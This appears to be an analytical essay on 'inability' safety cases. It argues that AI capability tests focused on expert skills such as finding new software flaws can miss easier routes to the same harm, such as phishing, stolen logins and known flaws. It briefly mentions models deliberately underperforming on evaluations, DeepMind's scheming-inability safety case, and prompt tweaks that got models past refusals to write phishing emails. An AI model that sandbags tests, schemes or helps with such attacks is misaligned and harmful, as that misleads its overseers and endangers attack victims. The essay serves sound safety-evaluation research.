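# Lower-skill techniques that reach the same harmful end as expert methods

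## How one harm can be reached by several routes

An inability argument is a claim that an AI system is safe because it could not cause or enable a given harm, even without safeguards. Developers of large AI models use this argument when deciding whether to release one. They pick a harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and test the model on tasks that seem to be steps toward it. If the model does badly, they conclude that nobody could use it to cause that harm. The argument is usually part of a safety case, a structured rationale for believing that a system is unlikely to do serious harm in the setting where people will use it.

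An inability argument claims that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares this to saying that a diamond is safe because the robber is an infant. That argument holds wherever the robber goes, whereas the argument that the robber is in jail depends on the jail. For AI, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) says that an inability argument holds "even absent any safeguards". Developers have relied heavily on such arguments. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls them core to safety cases so far, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual inference that a model needs no mitigations because it lacks the capabilities for misuse. According to *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the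 British government's AI Security Institute, anyone who uses a capability test to show that a system is safe is making an inability argument, whether or not they say so.

Evaluators can't responsibly test whether a model would help to black out a city, so they use a proxy task that is safe to run and whose result stands in for the ability to cause the real harm. In cybersecurity this is often a capture-the-flag task (CTF), in which the model breaks into a test system and scores by recovering a hidden string. Many proxies are expert-skill proxies, which test a skill that few people have, such as finding previously unknown software flaws. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) note that most threats either need several capabilities or have several paths to harm, and they advise evaluators to concentrate on a few critical ones: the bottlenecks, the most challenging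 parts, and whatever lets an attacker scale up. The bottlenecks and the most challenging parts will often involve expert skills, which is a good reason to choose expert-skill proxies.

A route is a sequence of steps by which an attacker could reach a given harm. Most harms have several routes, so attackers don't have to take the difficult one. Technique substitution means replacing a technique that needs expert skill with one that needs less and serves the same end. For example, a criminal who wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom could develop an exploit, a piece of code that uses a software flaw to gain access. Or he could call the help desk, pretend to be a doctor who has forgotten her password, and log in with the new one (social engineering), or use a password that someone else has already stolen (credential theft). A spy who wants to read a company's mail could look for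 a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, or use a known vulnerability that the company hasn't fixed, which is usually far less work. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak could try to design a novel pathogen or use an existing one.

Clymer and colleagues' standard inability argument has six premises. The last is that the red team, the testers who play the attacker, is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers at thinking of strategies. They also say that red teams will inevitably miss some strategies. So a developer can run every test perfectly and still be wrong about the harm if nobody tested the route an attacker would take.

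### Attack trees

Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) describes a way to map these alternatives. The attacker's goal goes at the top, with the ways of reaching it below. Each of those is broken down in turn until the actions are concrete enough to judge. Branches under an OR node are alternatives, while branches under an AND node are steps that the attacker must complete together. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting the safe open, learning the combination, or having installed the safe badly in the first place (OR). One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires both that the thief listen in and that the owner say the numbers aloud (AND).

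The analyst then assigns a value to each of the lowest branches and carries the values upward. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an AND node, whose branches are the steps of one route, is possible only if all its branches are. An OR node, whose branches are alternative routes, is possible if any of them is. If the values are costs, an AND node costs the sum of its branches, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch.

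Making one route more expensive raises the cost of an attack only as far as the price of the next cheapest route. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to a person who knows the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person better, so that the bribe would have to be $80,000. The thief would then switch to the next cheapest method, which is probably hiring thugs to make threats, for $60,000. The cheapest attack now costs $40,000 more than before, although the bribe went up by $60,000.

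The example closest to AI testing is PGP, a program that encrypts e-mail. In the 1990s people argued about how long its encryption keys should be. Schneier drew the attack tree for reading a PGP-encrypted message and found that breaking the encryption was far from the best attack. An attacker could record the passphrase as the victim typed it, or watch the screen as the victim read the message. Schneier compared doubling the key length to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy would run into it. Even if an AI system failed a demanding test of whether it could break the encryption, that failure would not show whether it could help a person read someone else's mail.

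Which branches of the tree matter depends on the attacker. A bored graduate student probably won't bribe anyone, but an organised criminal might. An analyst can search the same tree for the cheapest attack or for the best low-skill one. The tree may also omit attacks that the people drawing it didn't think of. Schneier suggests passing it to someone else to add their ideas, for months if necessary, and concedes that an attack may still be missing.

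### What a failed test proves

Suppose a developer tests one step, S, and finds that an attacker who uses the model has almost no chance of completing it. If every feasible route to the harm includes S, the harm cannot happen without S, so

P(harm) ≤ P(S).

A tiny chance of S then means a tiny chance of harm, so the inability argument holds even if the developer doesn't know how hard the other steps are.

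If even one route does not need step S, the chance of the harm is at least the chance that this route succeeds, and P(S) is no longer an upper bound. The developer can still defend the argument by showing that every other route is at least as hard as the tested one. If there are n routes and none is more likely to succeed than the tested route, the chance of harm is at most n times the chance of that route, which stays small as long as n is modest. Failing a proxy for one step therefore shows inability to cause the harm only if every feasible route needs that step, or if every other route is at least as hard for this attacker using this system.

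A route that is hopeless for an unaided amateur may become practical once a model writes the messages or explains the error codes, and this may happen without any change in the tested skill.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state the first condition in *Declare and Justify*, that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. An unanticipated alternative path would leave the developer without a strong argument. They want regulators to make developers publish this assumption and defend it. They think it might be defensible where the worry is human misuse, provided evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no way to defend it at present for AI systems that act on their own, since such a system might reach the goal in ways that no human would try. The AI Security Institute relies on the second condition when it advises starting from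 the "easiest" ways of causing harm, on the grounds that a system that can't manage those very likely can't manage the harder ones. That reasoning is sound if the routes tested really are the easiest.

A flaw-finding test of a model working alone also leaves out what the attacker can do. Even if the model fails, the attacker may be able to find flaws himself, or may know someone who can, and want help only with the later steps. P(S) in the inequality above is the chance for the attacker and the model together, and a test of the model alone gives at best a rough estimate of it.

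A claim that a skill is necessary should also say what it is necessary for. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one biological design test as "necessary but not sufficient" for a capability threshold concerned with novel weapons. That may well be right, but a skill needed to design something new may not be needed to do harm with something that already exists. A model that fell short on such a test would therefore have shown inability on only one route to harm.

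A model can also substitute an easier method during a test. Gekker and colleagues describe a task in which a model must exploit a flaw in code it is given. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, or if the model can look it up online, a pass shows only that the model can use a flaw somebody else discovered. Cutting off internet access would fix part of this, but real attackers have the internet. For an inability argument, the test with internet access is arguably better, because a model that fails even when it could have looked up the answer has also failed at the easier skill of using a known flaw, at least for that flaw.

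### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and describe no real attacker, target or AI system. An attacker wants to damage a company's systems and has two routes. On the exploit route he must find a new flaw (probability 0.02), build a working exploit for it (0.2) and then operate inside the network without getting caught (0.5). On the password route he must obtain a valid login (0.05) and then operate inside in the same way (0.5). Each number is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps on that route have succeeded, so the chance of a route is the product of its steps:

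- Exploit route: 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 0.2%.
- Password route: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

Suppose the attacker now gets an AI system. It doesn't help with finding flaws, so that step stays at 0.02. But it writes convincing messages, which raises the chance of obtaining a login to 0.10, and it helps an intruder navigate an unfamiliar network, which raises the chance of operating there successfully to 0.8. The password route's chance of success rises from 2.5% to 8%. A developer who tested only flaw-finding would have recorded no change.

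If the company then protects its logins so well that the chance of obtaining one is 0.001 with or without AI, the order reverses, and the exploit route becomes four times as likely as the password route.

| | Ordinary target, no AI | Ordinary target, with AI | Protected logins, no AI | Protected logins, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a new flaw | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Build an exploit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
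| Obtain a login | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Operate inside | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Exploit route | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| Password route | 2.5% | 8% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Either route | 2.7% | 8.3% | 0.25% | 0.40% |

The bottom row assumes the attacker can try both ways in and the two attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is the sum of the two chances minus their product. Multiplying that by the chance of operating inside gives the total. If he has time for only one attempt, he will pick the better route, and the totals fall slightly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to quantify the risk of AI-assisted attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiply conditional probabilities along a chain of steps, and they distinguish OR, where an attacker can try every technique, from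 CHOICE, where he can try only one.

Changing the tested skill while holding everything else fixed shows how much that skill matters. Suppose a later model raises flaw-finding tenfold, to 0.2. On the ordinary target, the total rises from 8.3% to 10.9%, an increase of less than a third. Where the logins have strong protection, it rises from 0.40% to 3.3%, about eight times as much. A test of flaw-finding is therefore nearly decisive for the company with protected logins, though nearly irrelevant for the ordinary one. A company with such protection is a hardened target, meaning that someone has removed the common weaknesses and the easy routes fail.

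Even with protected logins, the flaw-finding test misses part of the AI system's effect. The system still raises the total from 0.25% to 0.40% because it helps with operating inside, a step the test doesn't measure. The low flaw-finding score does set a limit on the exploit route, which can't succeed more than 2% of the time while the chance of finding a flaw stays at 0.02, however good the model gets at the later steps.

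### Whether the easier route works, and whether AI adds to it

People often confuse whether the easier route works with whether the AI system adds anything to it. The easier route works on the ordinary target 2.5% of the time without AI. The second question is about uplift, or how much more an attacker can do with the AI system than with the other means available.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure uplift by dividing the performance of people who have the AI system by the performance of people who have only conventional tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the system adds nothing. In the invented example, the ratio is 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 for the password route, 1.6 for the exploit route, and 1 for flaw-finding, the one skill the developer tested. If people could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite,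 which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the closest scrutiny.

To get at uplift they ask for at least three groups of results: people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. A capture-the-flag score for a model working by itself comes from the middle group. It measures absolute ability, which can mislead in either direction. A model might do a task very well and add nothing, because the people who would want to do it can do it already. Or it might fail every task when left alone and still be a great help to a person who knows which questions to put to it. (The word itself is slippery. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.)

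Keeping the two questions apart is fair to developers, because criminals getting into companies with stolen passwords is no evidence against a model that doesn't help them do it. If the login step had stayed at 0.05 and operating at 0.5, the password route would have remained at 2.5%, and the developer could truthfully say that the model had changed nothing. But testing the difficult steps alone is enough only if AI adds nothing to the easy routes, which is an empirical claim that such tests cannot support. Expert-skill proxies can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the easy routes are already open to everyone, so anything AI newly contributes must come at the difficult steps, but this defence depends on the same claim.

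A simple before-and-after comparison of success rates can miss the uplift an AI system gives. If a route already works nine times in ten, no AI system can raise its success rate by a factor of more than about 1.1, so the comparison would show almost no uplift. The attacker may still gain a lot by attacking more often. Someone who makes 40 attempts a year, each with a 2.5% chance of success, can expect one success, and someone who makes 400 at the same rate can expect ten. Murray and colleagues allow for this by estimating the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

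Some developers define a threshold by a specific technique. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework whose threshold for cyberattacks is "material uplift", beyond publicly available research or tools, that would enable a moderately skilled person to "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation. Existing tools are the right baseline for measuring uplift. Read literally, though, the threshold covers only the exploit route. The AI system in the example would not cross it, even though it more than tripled the chance of success by the password route.

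It is harder to tell how much AI adds to the easier routes in practice. Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios, including phishing (deceptive messages) by amateurs and data theft with purchased credentials. In their model, AI with late-2025 capabilities raised expected harm in seven of the nine. Across the scenarios, initial access, when an attacker first gets into a target's systems, was one of the three attack stages where AI helped most. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact figures for decisions. Human experts supplied the estimates for only one scenario, in which attackers exploit a flaw in a public-facing application, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. The estimates also depend on AI scores from two sets of tests, one using capture-the-flag tasks and the other real software flaws. Murray and colleagues list the lack of a social engineering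 benchmark among their limitations, so their estimate of how much AI helps a phisher is based on how well AI handles technical security tasks.

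## A safety-case template that tests vulnerability discovery

In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) published a template for arguing that an AI system is too weak to make cyberattacks worse. The template sets out the steps from a low test score to the conclusion that a model is safe, so a reader can find the steps that fail when an attacker has an easier route.

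The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". Arguments break a claim into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a test result or other evidence to support it directly. Many of these steps depend on a further assumption, which the notation records as a side-claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim despite the evidence for it.

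Most of the arguments use either decomposition or substitution. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, with a side-claim that no part is missing. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, to argue that a system is bad at finding flaws, a developer shows that it failed a set of flaw-finding exercises and adds a side-claim that the exercises resemble real conditions. This is different from an attacker substituting one technique for another.

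### From "no unacceptable risk" to a test score

The template's top-level claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably. They then split cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques that people already observe and understand, and novel ones, which would use AI in ways nobody has seen.

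The template doesn't ask developers to test for novel attacks, since nobody knows what to test. It asks them to watch for such attacks after release and have a plan for taking the system offline. It lists two defeaters for this approach: the harm might happen before monitoring catches it, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Attacks that use deceptive phone calls, stolen passwords or known flaws are conventional, so they belong in the branch that developers are supposed to test.

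For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. The template ranks attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state, and defines uplift as raising an attacker to the level of a higher tier. The ways of causing harm include finding and exploiting flaws, developing malware, and spear phishing, which uses personal information to trick particular people into revealing secrets. Targets range from hardened critical national infrastructure, such as a well-defended power grid, to "soft targets", which the paper defines as anything other than critical infrastructure.

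The template works through only one risk model in full. In it, a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst, wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. He has up to $1,000, several weeks and little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. The developer claims that the AI system can't raise him to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", somebody with one to three years' professional experience.

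The developer tests this with two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one on discovering flaws and one on exploiting them. The discovery tasks start below expert level with locating a known flaw from a short description, move on to flaws that existing tools can find, and end with complex new ones. Ideally, people from each tier would attempt the tasks too, so that the developer knows what score corresponds to an apprentice. The lowest-level claim in the safety case is then that the system did not beat the apprentice's score, which the test results can settle.

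The rest of the template deals with whether the evaluators measured the system's full ability. They might have used poor prompts, or the system might have underperformed on purpose. Training it on demonstrations of the task is one way to check, but Goemans and colleagues note in a footnote that this can also fail, because the system might be unable to follow the demonstrated method and still succeed by one the evaluators hadn't thought of.

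### Whether the tested risk model is the easiest

Because developers can't test every risk model, Goemans and colleagues ask them to identify the unacceptable ones comprehensively and evaluate at least the "easiest", those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. In principle, this leaves attackers no easier, untested route to switch to.

A system's failure on the easiest risk model rules out the harder ones only if any system that could enable a harder one could also enable the easiest. The developer therefore needs to rank risk models by difficulty. The template ranks attackers and roughly ranks targets, but it doesn't rank ways of causing harm. Suppose the same data analyst uses spear phishing against the same infrastructure instead of looking for a vulnerability. The template doesn't establish which is easier. If the two can't be ranked, a system that fails at one might still succeed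 at the other, so the developer has to test the easiest risk model for each way of causing harm.

The worked example is probably not the easiest even among risk models about finding flaws, since many targets are less well defended than infrastructure. Infrastructure is still a reasonable choice because the harm has to be unacceptable, and breaking into a small business's website isn't severe enough. But spear phishing against the same infrastructure could do just as much damage, so severity doesn't justify leaving it out.

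The ranking of attackers creates another problem, because which risk model counts as easiest depends on whether the developer measures the distance to the harm or to the next tier. A complete novice needs more help than a data analyst to damage a power grid, so the novice's risk model is harder when measured by distance to the harm. But the template defines uplift by tiers, and raising a novice to the level of a data analyst presumably takes less help than raising a data analyst to the level of a security professional.

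Tasks may also not rank in the same order of difficulty for AI systems as for people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested AI on deceiving people at about the time the template came out. The study randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups and counted how many clicked a link in an email. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human intervention. A system could therefore be close to expert level at deceiving people but still be placed near the bottom of the ladder because it scored below an apprentice at finding flaws.

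Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the 54% figures is around 20 percentage points either way. This makes the tie with the experts uncertain, but the gap between the AI emails and the ordinary scam is too wide to put down to chance. The experts also sent one email to their whole group, whereas the AI system wrote a separate one for each person. The volunteers came mostly from universities and had agreed to receive marketing emails, and those who clicked a link might not have handed over a password.

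An AI that writes excellent phishing emails may not help phishers much. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. If so, phishers were limited more by access to web addresses than by their writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of fluent writing would also be the wrong proxy for phishing risk.

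That is a good objection for mass scams but a weaker one for an attack on a chosen infrastructure operator, because the attacker has to convince particular employees and can't wait for the most gullible people to answer. He also has to research those employees, and Heiding and colleagues automated this step too, getting accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. National counts of phishing reports are a poor guide to attacks of this kind. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves accept that criminals may just be adopting AI gradually.

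The developer therefore has to show that the tested risk model is the easiest, but the template requires rather little evidence for this. The developer may cite risk modelling by an authoritative third party or have outsiders validate its own. Both options rely on expert opinion about difficulty, without requiring anyone to try the alternatives. If the tested risk model is of middling difficulty, an AI system's failure at it rules out the harder ones but not the easier ones.

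### The claims that an untested route defeats

An easier route can make the template's argument fail in three places. The labels come from the template, where the number gives the level in the diagram and an "x" marks a side-claim.

| Label | What the developer claims | How an untested route defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| C3.x | The selection of risk models is adequate | The data analyst tricks an employee into giving him access, and no tested risk model covers this |
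| C4.x | Falling short on either set of tasks means the worked example is of no concern | He uses a published flaw, so he needs no help with discovery and a low discovery score is irrelevant |
| C5.1 | The tasks strongly indicate whether the system can help him find flaws in real infrastructure | The system helps him work out which published warnings apply to the operator's software, which the tasks leave out |

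A failure at C3.x does the most damage, because the system may still make conventional attacks easier even if everything the developer claims about the worked example is true. The word "either" in C4.x creates a subtler problem, because the system's failure at discovery or exploitation blocks the route only for an attacker who needs help with that step.

Much of the growing literature on C5.1, the question of whether capture-the-flag scores reflect real hacking, suggests that the scores overstate AI systems' hacking ability. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that in a typical exercise the target is already identified, a flaw is known to exist and nobody is defending. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) finds that models often use shortcuts to obtain the hidden string. On Cybench, a public set of tasks that Goemans and colleagues suggest drawing on,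 the typical model recovered the string in 36% of runs, and only 62% of those recoveries were genuine.

These errors mostly make an inability argument more conservative, because a system that fails when it is shown the target will probably also fail when it has to find one. Some evaluators now spread their tasks over more stages of an attack, as in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). But making the flaw-finding tasks more realistic still doesn't cover attacks that trick an employee, because the exercises include no employees.

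The template lists eight defeaters. The one about missing risk models, D3.1, is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret for reasons of national security. It doesn't cover phishing and stolen passwords, which everybody knows about. A developer could fill the gap with one more side-claim next to C3.x and one more defeater against it. Neither is in the template, but they might read:

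> Side-claim C3.y: For this attacker and target, every other feasible route to the same harm is either at least as hard as the tested route for an attacker who has the AI system, or one that the AI system does not materially help with.
>
> Defeater D3.2: The AI system fails both sets of tasks but materially helps a technical non-expert cause the same harm by deceiving staff, using a stolen login or exploiting a known flaw.

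To support C3.y, the developer would list the routes to the target and compare how well attackers do on each route with and without the system. Experiments with human participants would be best, although Goemans and colleagues warn that they are expensive and hard to make realistic. Where an experiment isn't practical, experts could estimate the difference, but the developer would have less confidence in the result.

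A developer can't answer D3.2 by running the same tests more carefully. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes defeaters that contradict a claim, those that question the evidence, and those that question the inference from the evidence to the claim. D3.2 contradicts C3.y by challenging what the developer infers from the test scores, not the scores themselves.

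Adding C3.y would also lower the developer's stated confidence. Barrett and colleagues calculate that if a conclusion depends on seven independent components all being true, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Leaving C3.y out of that calculation treats it as certain. If the developer instead adds it as an eighth independent component and is 80% sure of it (an invented figure), confidence in the conclusion falls to about 76%.

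### How far the authors stand behind the example

Goemans and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They call the template a proof of concept, say it doesn't guarantee safety, and present their risk models as illustrative, not exhaustive. A developer who followed their instructions would have to consider spear phishing, which is on their list. So the objection applies mainly to a developer who copies the worked example as a complete safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches a simpler inability argument, has a similar disclaimer that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound.

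They also leave open whether a developer has identified all the relevant risk models, and they call dealing with this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for such safety cases. They want a broader notion of uplift that counts larger or more frequent attacks. This matters particularly for easy routes, because a phisher who sends ten times as many good emails hasn't necessarily moved up a tier.

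The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a system's scores approach the danger threshold. This is sensible for the tested skill, but the scores don't measure whether the system could cause the same harm by an untested route.

### Later work on proxies and missing routes

Barnett and Thiergart separate the assumption that the developer has considered every relevant way of causing harm from the assumption that the proxy tasks are valid. In their template, the first appears in C3.x and the second in C4.x and C5.1. They propose that outside experts review the justification for both, and that development stop if it is inadequate. They make an exception to publication where it would alert attackers to new methods, but publishing a list of routes that includes phishing and stolen passwords would give attackers no new information.

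A common safeguard against a misleading test is a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the system easier versions of the dangerous task to see how far it is from managing the real one. This works well for a single route to harm, but a system might be far from finding a new flaw in a power grid's software and already be useful for deceiving the people who run it. They also propose that a third-party red team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which the regulator would read alongside the developer's safety case. This fits the problem better because the red team has good reason to look for a route that the developer left out.

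Barrett and colleagues also want outside challengers, and their checklist for developers asks about low-skill but persistent attackers. To illustrate confirmation bias, they describe a developer who notices that its proxy task is very difficult and replaces it with an easier one. But when they work through the template, they expand the branch on novel attacks, so they never examine whether vulnerability discovery is the easiest conventional route.

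Outside reviewers have since tested a claim that a particular skill is necessary, though in a different field. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests indicated that Gemini fell short. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for severe harms that had required no stealth.

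The reviewers found two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the important factors were access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls. Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike is a better one, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Although it was an accident rather than a plot, it shows that damage on this scale doesn't require stealth.

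The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked top-level stealth in real use. They recommended that outside reviewers map the paths to harm independently and compare the result with the developer's list, which is the kind of check C3.x needs. Their review took six people about one day a week for three months.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) starts from the same DeepMind case but relies mainly on control measures and other safeguards. It notes that many of the remaining doubts "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" and finds a strong case for removing the inability branch. However, safeguards, like tests, can miss lower-skill techniques if developers design them around expert skills. Heiding and colleagues used simple prompt changes to get past the models' refusals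 to write phishing emails, and the models never refused to research the targets.

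## How attackers get in: breach records and banned accounts

Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test the easiest way of causing harm, and records of real attacks can help identify it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* sorts thousands of breaches by how the attacker got in, which shows the routes that worked. In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of accounts it had banned for using its Claude models in malicious cyber activity. The study shows what attackers wanted AI to help them with.

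### How breaches began

Verizon, an American telecoms company, has published its report for 19 years. The 2026 edition covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers, supplied cases, which Verizon put into a common vocabulary so that it could count them together. Of more than 31,000 incidents, over 22,000 were breaches, meaning that data was confirmed to have reached someone who shouldn't have it. An attack that shut down a power station without exposing any data would be an incident but not a breach.

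Attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% in the previous edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). They began 16% with phishing, 13% with credential abuse (such as logging in with a stolen password) and 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker persuades the victim with an invented story in a live conversation, often by phone. These shares exclude breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their own access. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, this is the first time in the report's 19-year history that credential abuse has not ranked first.

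Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon changed how it counts. It treated pretexting as a separate way in for the first time, so a breach that began with a caller talking a help desk into resetting a password may now count as pretexting. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been 16%, still about half the figure for exploitation.

The figures above describe only the earliest step that investigators could identify. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began that way. They exploited flaws at some point in 32%, barely more than the 31% that began with exploitation. So attackers exploited flaws mostly to get in, but they often abused credentials after they were inside.

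The mix also varies by industry, so a developer worried about a particular target can't rely on the overall percentages alone. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), 42% of breaches in retail began with exploitation, compared with only 20% in healthcare. In finance, 22% began with exploitation and 35% with phishing or credential abuse. The entry for utilities, the industry closest to the power grid in the safety-case template, gives no breakdown by route, though it lists espionage as a motive in 71% of breaches.

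### Known and unknown flaws within the 31%

The 31% figure doesn't separate known vulnerabilities from zero-days. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's summary for executives, describes the leading route as the exploitation of "known software vulnerabilities", but Verizon's category isn't limited to known ones. Nor does the figure mean that attackers had discovered a new flaw in almost a third of breaches.

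Verizon reports that attackers had used 29% of the flaws in the American government's catalogue of exploited flaws before anyone disclosed them publicly. But of the catalogued flaws that attackers were still exploiting almost every day, 80% dated from before 2024. Both figures count flaws, not breaches, and one flaw may let attackers into a single organisation or into hundreds. In July 2025, for example, Chinese groups used a chain of zero-days in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into hundreds of networks.

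Somebody had to discover the SharePoint zero-days only once, and attackers could then use them against one victim after another. Even an exact count of zero-day breaches would therefore overstate how often an attacker had to find a flaw.

However, about 69% of these breaches began without an exploited flaw, so at most about 31% could have begun with a zero-day. The true share is probably lower, because many of the exploited flaws were old. Attackers therefore don't always need to discover a new flaw to breach ordinary targets.

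It is unclear how much of the rise from 20% to 31% reflects a change in attackers' behavior. Verizon says it made more effort this year to collect data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. If those campaigns tend to use one flaw against many victims, including more of them would raise exploitation's share of breaches even if attackers' behavior stayed the same. Verizon also warns that ransomware, which featured in 48% of breaches, may be overrepresented because cases are so easy to obtain.

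Verizon suggests that attackers may already be using AI to find and exploit more flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Help Net Security doubts this because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. It blames slow patching instead.

### From a share of breaches to a chance of success

In an appendix to Verizon's report, risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to treat the report's percentages as probabilities. Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, but that doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. The data include only attacks that succeeded, that someone noticed, and that a contributor had enough detail about to report.

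For any route r, let n be the number of attempts, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a successful attempt ends up in the records. The expected share of recorded breaches that began by that route is then approximately

share(r) = (n × s × d for route r) ÷ (the sum of n × s × d over all routes).

An inability argument depends on s, the chance of success for an attacker who has the AI system. We can't calculate s from Verizon's data, because they leave out failed attacks. In the invented example from the first section, the password route succeeded 2.5% of the time without AI and the exploit route 0.2%. Suppose attackers tried the exploit route 12.5 times as often, and both kinds of breach were equally likely to be recorded. Each route would then account for half the recorded breaches, even though a password attempt was 12.5 times as likely to work. That difference in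 attempts is quite possible, since an attacker can scan the internet for a flaw automatically, whereas phoning help desks takes somebody's time.

Some routes are probably also more likely than others to appear in breach records. An intruder with a valid password looks much like an employee, so the victim may never notice the intrusion, or may be unable to work out how the intruder got in. Verizon leaves unknown values out of its percentages, so routes that leave few traces may look rarer than they are. Its margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points either way for the full sample, covers random sampling error but not these biases.

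The records also count every breach once, however much damage it did. The median ransom payment in Verizon's data was $139,875, whereas the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case set their financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. The records are good evidence of how criminals break into large numbers of companies. They are weaker evidence about the rare catastrophic attack that a developer most needs to rule out, because someone attempting one may have more money and patience and may choose a better-defended target.

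### What the banned accounts used AI for

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to identify particular techniques. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attacks into tactics, such as gaining initial access, and techniques for carrying them out. They recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used AI for 16 techniques.

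The accounts used AI mostly to prepare attacks. About 560 accounts, or 67%, used it to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to another inside a network). Some attackers asked Claude for code and others had it carry out the technique itself, so these counts don't measure how many attacks succeeded.

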